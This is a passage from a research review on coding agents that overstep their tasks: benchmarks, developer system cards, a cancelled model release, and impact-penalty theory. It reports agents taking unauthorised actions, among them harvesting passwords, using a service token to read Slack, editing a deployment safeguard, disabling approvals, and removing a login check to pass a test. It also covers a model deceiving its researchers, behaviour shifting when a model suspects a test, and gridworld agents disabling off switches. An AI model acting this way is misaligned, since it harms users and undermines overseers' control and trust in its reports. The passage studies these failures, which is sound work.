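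The researchers call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read something sensitive, such as the user's command history. Considering or announcing an action without taking it doesn't count.

Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed rules such as "`.env.old` no longer exists". A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. The software checks the rules without using a language model as a judge. It logs the agent's shell commands and internal tool calls, and compares the files before and after the run.

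The scenarios began as 101 hand-designed cases in 24 categories, including excessive cleanup, collecting credentials and bypassing security checks. The researchers generated five variants of each by changing the wording, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the prompt stated the boundary. They then checked each variant against three scripted behaviours, one cautious, one moderate and one aggressive. In another cleanup scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file and triggers one trap, and the aggressive script deletes two whole directories and triggers two. A variant qualifies only if the aggressive script triggers every trap that the cautious one does and at least one more. The researchers rejected five of the 505 variants, all because they were duplicates, so this check excluded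 none.

Two people relabelled 50 runs to test the rules, which had flagged 25 of them. Their labels supported 19 of the flags and added none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms were in one category, which covers files that change between a check and an action. In a repeat of the experiment, that category made up roughly 13% to 22% of the hits in three of the four harnesses, so the true rates are probably a little lower than the published ones.

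### Rates by model and harness

The main experiment covered about 7,500 runs. The table shows the share that were overeager.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | n/a |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex 13.8% |
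| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | n/a |

The highest figure, for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, is less certain than the paper's reported 500 runs suggest, because the counts of the most serious traps only make sense if there were about 159. With only 159 or so runs, the margin of error would give a range of about 21% to 35%, still far above the same model's 1.1% in OpenHands.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than the model, and attribute OpenHands' low rates to its practice of asking before continuing. That explanation is doubtful, because they switched off confirmation prompts in all four harnesses. Some other part of OpenHands, such as its built-in instructions, may be responsible. Its agents completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than in any other harness, so doing less work doesn't fully explain the low rates.

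Because the prompts were off, the rates describe agents working unattended. A user who had to approve each command could have stopped many of these actions.

An overeager run can also pass an evaluation that checks only whether the agent completed the task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to deploy a service to a test environment. GLM-4.6, running in Claude Code, searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and successfully deployed the service.

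### Stating the boundary in the prompt

Telling an agent exactly what it may touch makes any violation clear, but Qu and colleagues argue that it spoils a benchmark's measurement. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent normally has to infer it. If the prompt contains the list, the agent only has to check its actions against it.

The test used 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code. Each prompt had two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph on the scope of the user's consent.

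| Model | Overeager with the paragraph | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With the paragraph, GLM-4.6 would have seemed perfectly safe. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers regenerated the scenarios with a different random seed, MiniMax's rate without the paragraph was only 6.6%. In the main set of 500, where other scenario features also varied, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs with no stated boundary and 11.8% with an explicit one. That difference could easily be chance.

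Stronger evidence comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

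However, agents don't always stay within stated boundaries. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) estimated that eight models crossed a stated boundary in 13% to 66% of runs on security tasks that had no permitted way to reach the goal.

### What Anthropic reports

AI companies publish a system card for most major models, describing how they tested the model. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic says its main new concern about the model is reckless action in pursuit of a user's goal, and describes two tests for this behavior.

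In the first, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't ask a person for advice. Another model simulates the results of its commands. The model fails if it takes a destructive action or gives up before looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too early in another 0.5%, which Anthropic calls a significant improvement over all its previous models.

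Counting both failures matters, because a model that refused every difficult task would never destroy anything.

The second test used real Claude Code sessions from inside Anthropic in which a model had deleted files, killed running jobs or forced changes through Git without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which sessions the researchers used. Both models chose one less than half the time, even though a model had previously gone wrong at that point. The same agent may therefore behave well on one run and badly on another in the same situation.

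Later system cards report further progress, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than for Opus 4.7. In monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. All of these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. This rate can't be compared with Qu and colleagues' figures, because a completion is a single reply and one task can involve hundreds. Anthropic's monitoring also covers ordinary work, while the benchmark contains a trap in every scenario.

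Rare cases can still be serious. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and identified two recurring problems: recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was working on the real internet. The company considers these incidents more serious than the behaviour described in its earlier system cards.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether a model respects limits. The first three rows below are for the highest reasoning setting.

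| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or evaded a block after a second model had rejected its command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around an access error or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a system outside its assigned target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
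| Seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI made most of these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates are more useful for comparing the models than for estimating their behavior in everyday use. The last row is closest to ordinary programming. For that test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

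Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better than it would outside a test. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

In the flagged cases, Astra, a coding agent, overreached. A user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. A third user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval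 for each action, and scheduled the helper to run.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. That habit would explain why explicit boundaries help. But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. In a sample of the UK institute's runs where violations were more likely, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and still often went beyond it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5 and found signs that, while taking reckless or destructive actions, the model was aware that they were transgressive.

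### GPT-6.1 Astra

The improvement did not carry over to OpenAI's next model. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays the report.

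OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one concerning authorised scope and the other whether the model accurately reported its actions. The combination is particularly bad for users, because an agent's own report may be their only way to learn what it did outside the patch.

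The problem is hard to train away because, as Jain says in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), OpenAI has to find the line "between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. An agent that stops at every error message is safe but not very useful. Training it to persist may lead it to treat an access restriction as another error to work around.

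### The developers' written rules

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do as one of the standards of good professional work. It also says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

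Under OpenAI's system card, a model whose command is rejected may stop or look for a safer alternative, but it must not try something similar. OpenAI also expects the model to recognise that some actions are inappropriate even when they would help with the task and nothing blocks them. A separate policy for office work requires the user's approval for actions such as purchases and certain messages. With that policy, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell by more than half, while Astra's barely changed.

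### Is this the same tendency as over-editing?

An agent that adds 60 lines to a one-line fix and an agent that deletes a credentials file both do more than the user asked. If the two behaviors share a cause, the models that over-edit most should also take the most out-of-scope actions. None of the studies described here measured both behaviors in the same runs, so this can only be checked by comparing results from different experiments.

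The three models that appear in both kinds of study don't fit that prediction. GPT-5.6 Luna left the least unneeded code of the 18 models that Goel and colleagues tested, but in OpenAI's office tests without the approval policy, its 19.7% rate of unintended outcomes was the highest of four models. GPT-6 Astra left more unneeded code than Luna but had the lowest rate of unintended outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fairly narrow edits to the short functions in Zhu and colleagues' study, but in Claude Code it had the highest overeager rate that Qu and colleagues recorded. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the tasks were very different.

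The effect of the harness (the software around the model) is better evidence that writing unneeded code and taking out-of-scope actions are distinct behaviours. Changing the harness barely altered Goel and colleagues' necessity scores, but Sonnet 4.6's overeager rate was 5.4% in Codex CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. The amount of unneeded code seems to depend mostly on the model, while out-of-scope actions also seem to depend heavily on the harness.

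The reasons for the extra actions also seem to differ in many cases. Over-editing adds things the task didn't need. In OpenAI's examples of the notification service and the emergency deployment, Astra acted as it did to finish the task, because the permitted route was blocked or slower. The tidied directory is more like over-editing, since the agent read "tidy" too broadly and deleting `.env.old` did nothing to complete the request. Qu and colleagues' benchmark has a category called scope creep, but only Codex CLI triggered any of that category's traps, in 9.3% of runs.

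A small code edit can also go beyond the requested task. In one case from the benchmark, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to make a failing test pass. The test failed with the message "unauthorized", so the agent replaced the login check with a comment. The test then passed, and anyone could open the administrator's page. The edit was small and confined to the code, much like the deletions that early repair tools produced, but it removed a protection that nobody had agreed to give up.

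A reward for finishing tasks could encourage both behaviours, since an agent loses no reward by adding extra code or ignoring a boundary that no test checks. But the two may need separate remedies. OpenAI penalised unauthorised actions while training GPT-6 Astra, and the model respects boundaries much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, its patches on SWE-bench Verified contain at least as much unneeded code as those of several models whose respect for boundaries did not improve as much.

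## Impact penalties and what they imply for patches

Before anyone measured coding agents' patches, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) had asked how an agent could complete a task without changing much else. One common proposal is an impact penalty, a deduction from the agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes. Most of this theory concerns toy worlds and hypothetical, very powerful AI, but it is relevant to patches because it shows how a plausible measure of change can reward the wrong behaviour.

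### Task reward minus impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from simple goals such as filtering spam, which a powerful enough AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. A list of everything it must not do would never be complete. They propose giving it this objective instead:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts.

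They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach without much difficulty, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Suppose the AI earns one point per spam message blocked, ordinary filtering carries a penalty of 1, and shutting down the internet carries a penalty of 1,000. With no limit on u, a shutdown that blocks ten million messages is easily worth the penalty. If u is capped at 100 points, ordinary filtering can earn 99, while the shutdown earns −900.

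To define R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. They describe each world by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, because the positions of atoms will always differ. In one version, R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would almost certainly change some of them.

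Choosing μ is harder. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also note that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) made the idea testable in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline state. The penalty should be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

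A simple penalty would ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since neither is reversible. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it also falls as the number of steps needed grows.

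A small gridworld (a toy environment made of squares) shows the difference. Five squares form a corridor, with the agent on the first and a box on the second. The agent can push the box but can't pull it or get past it, so it can't undo a push. There are ten possible arrangements with the agent to the left of the box.

| Box pushed to | Arrangements now out of reach | Penalty for being unable to return | Relative reachability penalty |
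|---|---|---|---|
| Third square | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fourth square | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fifth square | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a larger grid where the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it got permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route left it movable. Agents with the simple penalty took the shortest route, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

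Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards besides the one for its task. It never has to pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could get from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, R is now the task reward, and λ serves the same purpose as μ.

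Suppose the corridor has four auxiliary goals, each worth 1, for having the box on the second, third, fourth or fifth square. The first push rules out one of them, so the penalty is 1. The scale is 4, so the agent loses 0.25λ.

The hope is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can also still pursue the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. But completing the task can itself count as impact. In most of their gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which made every auxiliary reward unattainable. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

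Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also applies to gains in ability. An agent about to be shut down could earn more reward under almost any reward function by disabling its off switch. A penalty for losses alone would not count this gain, and agents with such penalties disabled the switch in several of the tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making useful changes.

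### How the baseline can go wrong

Both groups found that the choice of baseline matters as much as the measure of change. They compared three:

| Baseline | The world is compared with | Possible bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was when the agent started | Interference: the agent blocks changes that others make |
| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes the benefit of its own task |
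| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated interference in a simulated restaurant. Sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents with a starting-state baseline therefore took the sushi off the belt, even though this didn't get them to the goal any faster.

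In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

Agents with no impact penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible. Relative reachability with the wrong baseline scored 0 in both worlds, though the vase result is for its discounted form. A poorly designed impact penalty can therefore be worse than none.

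The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems by penalizing each action once, when the agent takes it. But an action's effects may come later. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, so the agent has to simulate what would happen next if it stopped acting. With such simulations, attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, while versions with the other two baselines each failed at least one.

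### Objections and replies

Two reviews question whether these methods would work outside gridworlds. One problem is that doing nothing is not always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction leads to a crash. If the baseline includes that crash, lesser harms can also go unpenalized. Designers could use a safer default, such as staying in the lane, but defining one for each task would require expert knowledge.

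It can also be right for an agent to undo its own actions. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. According to Lindner and colleagues, it permits all offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent while its task remains done, so the agent would lose reward by putting the vase back. They object that the continuing reward could outweigh later harms, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest working out what causes what, then letting the agent reverse the means (the open door) but not the consequences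 of the goal (the intact vase). In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel see some merit in allowing offsetting only over a short period, because other people may come to rely on older changes.

A deeper objection is that a larger impact isn't necessarily more harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller might choose a process that emits a little toxic waste over one that emits a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the measure counts a kilogram of either as the same impact. Designers could weight effects by how bad they are, but then they would have to specify human values, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

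Naiff and Goel reply that impact should still be easier to learn than values, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it is a major event. Overestimating impact is also less dangerous than underestimating it, since it only makes the agent less useful. This reply is convincing for catastrophes, which are far larger than anything the task requires, but it helps less with small corrections, where the necessary and unnecessary changes may be about the same size.

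Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects, for example through the weather. If an agent predicts these effects in detail, every action may carry a huge penalty, and the agent may do nothing. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, could help by averaging over disturbances unrelated to the agent. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that did this.

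A capable agent might also look for loopholes. If the penalty limits the agent's own power, it could build a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. Naiff and Goel point out that this loophole disappears if the penalty measures the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities. But the agent still estimates its impact with its own model of the world, so it could lower the penalty by distorting that model.

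### Penalties for language-model agents

Computing relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible for an agent with a terminal and an internet connection. Recent work keeps the penalty's structure but replaces the parts that can't be calculated.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to coding agents. Several weaker models score each candidate patch, and these scores replace calculated future rewards. The penalty is the total difference between a patch's scores and those of a low-effort baseline patch. The system raises the penalty's weight after a harmful choice and lowers it after safe ones.

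The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, with some of the high-effort patches deliberately made harmful. Always choosing the high-effort patch solved 29.0% of the issues, and always choosing the low-effort one solved 12.0%. With the penalty set to allow harmful patches in 5% of cases, the system met that target but solved only 14.3%, losing most of the benefit of the extra effort. The penalty doesn't measure size, so a long patch gets no extra penalty if the reviewing models score it the same as the short one.

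*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among agents that do favours for other teams' agents, sometimes harming a team that isn't present. A penalty for such harm cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in situations designed as traps, but it also reduced how often agents granted favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors a change had caused seemed instead to help agents choose safer ways of granting the favour.

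*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant that puts low impact ahead of its task, instead of trading the two off at a single rate. Its five objectives, in order of priority, are deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating any of the other objectives. This works only because the task reward has a limit, a condition Armstrong and Levinstein also set. The guarantees are theorems about an idealised assistant, so they don't show how a current language model would behave.

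### Treating a patch as impact

None of these papers uses an impact penalty to discourage unneeded edits, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation of the theory.

| In the theory | For a patch |
|---|---|
| Task reward | Whether the patch passes the tests |
| Baseline | The repository without the patch |
| Measure of deviation | Edit distance |
| Inaction | An empty patch |

The task reward is capped because a patch can't do better than pass. If the fault is already gone, as in FixedBench, an empty patch passes with no penalty and scores higher than any edit. If the fault is real, an empty patch still has no penalty but leaves users with the fault, which is a mild version of the problem with the car on the highway.

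The penalty's weight is easier to tune than Armstrong and Levinstein feared, because developers can try different values on test projects without endangering anyone. But one value may not suit every task. In the earlier example, the reward is the chance of passing minus λ times the edit size. A small fix that changes 5% of the code and has an 80% chance of passing beats an empty patch for any λ below 16. A large fix that must change 60% of the code and has a 50% chance of passing beats an empty patch only when λ is below about 0.83. With λ set to 1, the agent would make the small fix but not the large one.

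Zhu and colleagues' excess edit distance subtracts the size of a reference fix, so it penalizes unnecessary changes without penalizing those the fix requires. But someone must know the right fix in advance, which is possible in training and in benchmarks but not when a user reports a new bug.

### A colleague's commit

Suppose an agent needs to change two lines, and while it works a colleague commits 40 lines to another file. Measured from the repository's state when the agent started, the total change is 42 lines. The agent could reduce this to two by reverting the colleague's commit. As in the sushi problem, a starting-state baseline would reward the agent for undoing someone else's work.

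An inaction baseline includes the colleague's commit, because it would exist whether or not the agent had acted. The agent's fix then counts as two lines, and reverting the commit would raise the total to 42. In most coding benchmarks the two baselines are identical, because nobody else changes the repository during a run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), for instance, detects unrequested file changes by comparing the files with the original repository. That is reasonable when the agent works alone, but in a shared repository it could attribute other people's changes to the agent.

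*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows how returning to the starting state can destroy someone else's later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares both sets of changes with the saved copy, removed only the agent's edit. In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the row. A measure of how closely the result matches the starting state would give both the restored file and the deleted table a perfect score.

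The inaction baseline isn't always right either. In SWE-Touch, it would penalize the agent for removing the simulated user's conflicting code, even though the agent usually had to remove it to succeed. An agent can't determine from any baseline which of other people's changes the user wants to keep.

Offsetting is less of a problem for patches than in gridworlds, because an agent can't collect its reward and then undo the fix if the tests run only on the final patch. Useful offsetting, such as deleting a temporary script, lowers the final edit distance, as it should. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* likewise ignores temporary files that the agent removes before finishing. A stepwise measure would penalize creating the script and might penalize deleting it too. The churn that Jiang and colleagues measured over repeated refactoring also adds up every round's changes, even when they cancel out, so it is a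 better measure of wasted work than of what the agent leaves behind.

### A guard or a deletion

In the earlier label function example, the developers deleted the line that changes the capitals in names, while the agent added a guard that skips that line for names containing "Mc". Five example names are Ronald McDonald, Connor McGregor, Vincent van Gogh, Charles de Gaulle and Ada Lovelace.

| Patch | Lines added or removed | Lines left in the function body | Labels that change |
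|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | 1 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Add the guard | 2 | 5 | 2 of 5 |

A penalty on edit size could favour deleting the obsolete code when there is little of it, or adding a guard when there is more. A penalty on changed behaviour would usually favour the guard, because a guard typically affects only the reported case.

The guard is the worse patch because it leaves van Gogh's and de Gaulle's labels wrong. Impact penalties are based on the assumption that the present state of the world is mostly worth keeping. This is reasonable for a working program as a whole, but a bug report is evidence that some of the program's present behaviour is wrong. Xiong and colleagues handled this better in their filter for repair patches, because they expected a correct patch to change the program's behaviour in failing tests and leave it nearly unchanged in passing ones.

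A patch can also add code without changing the program's behaviour. Some of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues probed was inert guards or duplicate checks, which add to the edit distance and the reviewer's work but had no effect that the probes could detect.

### A deleted file

Suppose an agent deletes a 200-line file that has been committed to Git. The patch shows 200 removed lines, and anyone with the repository can restore them with one command. If the agent instead deletes a file that Git has never tracked, the patch shows nothing and there may be no other copy. A penalty based on edit distance would wrongly be larger for the first deletion, even though the second may be permanent.

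Relative reachability correctly ranks a deletion that one command can undo as having less impact than one that may make every state containing the file permanently unreachable. By this measure, deleting `.env.old`, the credentials file in Qu and colleagues' cleanup scenario, therefore had a large impact, although its impact measured by patch size was zero.

Such losses are common among reported incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents harming files or of attacks that could make them do so. Deletions made up 39%, and 42% involved harm outside the project, where its version history can't undo the damage. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how often agents cause such problems.

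Version control is only a partial safeguard even inside a project, because it can't restore edits that nobody committed. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can undo an action exactly only if someone recorded the whole earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and suggest that agents act alone only in the two mildest. They also found in tests that undoing a Git commit in the usual way restored the files but lost the record of any merge the agent had been partway through.

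*POLAR* (2026) scores an action for reversibility before the agent takes it. An action with an exact inverse can get the highest score, one that the agent can only compensate for gets a lower score, and one with effects outside the system gets zero. This resembles a reachability penalty, but it relies on descriptions of what each tool does instead of a search through all possible states.

A patch can also add code that does harm when it runs. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) describes a case in which code written to handle an error deletes a cache file before reporting the problem. The reference fix corrects the error handling without deleting anything. Git can undo such a patch, but it can't necessarily restore files the program deleted while running. A test that checks only the error handling would not catch the deletion.

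### What each measure captures

The three cases involve different kinds of impact, and each measure covers only some of them.

| Measure | Impact it captures | Impact it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance of the final patch | Text that a reviewer has to read | Changes in behaviour, and anything outside the repository |
| Program behaviour before and after | Changes that the program's users may notice | Obsolete code with no visible effect, and damage during the agent's session |
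| Files before and after | Unrequested changes to files, including untracked ones | Databases and messages, and whether anyone can restore the files |
| Reachability or reversibility | Permanent loss | The reviewer's time, and harm done before someone reverses the action |
| Attainable utility | Other goals that become easier or harder | Effects on goals that nobody thought to include |

A reversibility penalty would not account for most of the harm done by the agent that disabled a login check to make a test pass. One command could restore the check, but the system would be unprotected until somebody noticed.

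Attainable utility comes closest to explaining why leaving obsolete code in place is a problem. The code may do no harm today, but it can make later changes harder. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving agents the same later tasks on two versions of a project, one with the obsolete code and one without. None of the studies described here has done so.

Penalising edit distance is a reasonable way to discourage over-editing, because much of the harm is the work it creates for reviewers. It works poorly against out-of-scope actions, because an agent that had learned only to write shorter patches could still delete a credentials file without losing any reward.

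## Ways to make agents change less

Developers can ask an agent for smaller changes, train the underlying model to prefer them, or trim the patch once the agent has finished. All of these have worked to some degree, though some also break working fixes.

### Asking for a smaller change

Zhu and colleagues' original prompt asked models to fix and complete each broken function. In a second version, they added only the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

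Averaged over 50 combinations of model and reasoning level, the clause cut excess edit distance (how far a repair exceeds the known fix) from 0.195 to 0.131. It also cut added complexity by 26.6%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The effect was much the same in smaller open models and with reworded versions of the clause.

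The models that over-edited most improved most. Excess edits by GPT-5.5 with high reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had little excess to begin with, barely changed. But about two-thirds of the average excess remained, and GPT-5.5 with the clause still had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it.

Asking a model for minimal changes can also make repairs worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on two older models repairing buggy code. GPT-4's pass rate rose slightly in Python, from 84.5% to 86.9%, but fell from 69.5% to 56.0% in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. On the same Verilog tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Anyone adding such an instruction should check how it affects correctness for their own model and language.

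### Why a survey of existing systems found no benefit

Luo and colleagues concluded that asking for small patches barely helps, because the repair systems in their survey that explicitly asked for them produced slightly larger patches, on average, than those that didn't.

This doesn't contradict the experiment on broken functions, in which Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the model and the faults the same. The systems in the survey differed in many other ways, and developers may add the request because their system already over-edits.

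The survey found that systems with only implicit guidance had the smallest patches, but this doesn't necessarily mean that explicit requests for small patches fail. Teams may add such requests because their systems' patches are large. Suppose one system writes patches 400% larger than the developers', and a request for small patches reduces that to 250% larger. Another system's patches are only 150% larger without a request, so its team never adds one. A survey of the two would find larger patches in the system with the request, even though the request worked.

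The survey's line counts also included tests, and an instruction to preserve the original code gives an agent no reason to write fewer tests.

The research still lacks an experiment that runs the same current agent on the same real issues with and without the clause. Goel and colleagues planned to test preservation prompts on agents but deferred the experiment.

### Rewarding small repairs

A prompt has to be repeated for every task, whereas training could change what the model does by default. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten injected faults each. The model wrote 16 repairs for each program, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones with higher rewards:

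reward = 0.1 − 1.0 × excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

Because the penalty covers only the excess over the known fix, a repair loses nothing for changes that the fault requires.

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes, same size as the known fix | 0.10 |
| Passes, excess of 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes, excess of 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes, excess of 0.40 | −0.30 |
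| Fails | −0.20 |

The penalty is so severe that a working repair with an excess above 0.30 scores lower than a broken one. About a quarter of the passing repairs in the larger analysis of five models exceeded that level.

It reverses the incentive in the earlier invented example, where long patches passed 83% of the time and short ones 80%. If long patches had an excess of 0.30 and short ones 0.05, their average rewards would be −0.20 and 0.00.

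The trained model repaired 78.2% of programs with types of fault it had not seen in training. The version trained only for correctness repaired 73.5%, and its excess was nearly four times as large. Adding a penalty for complexity raised excess from 0.050 to 0.151.

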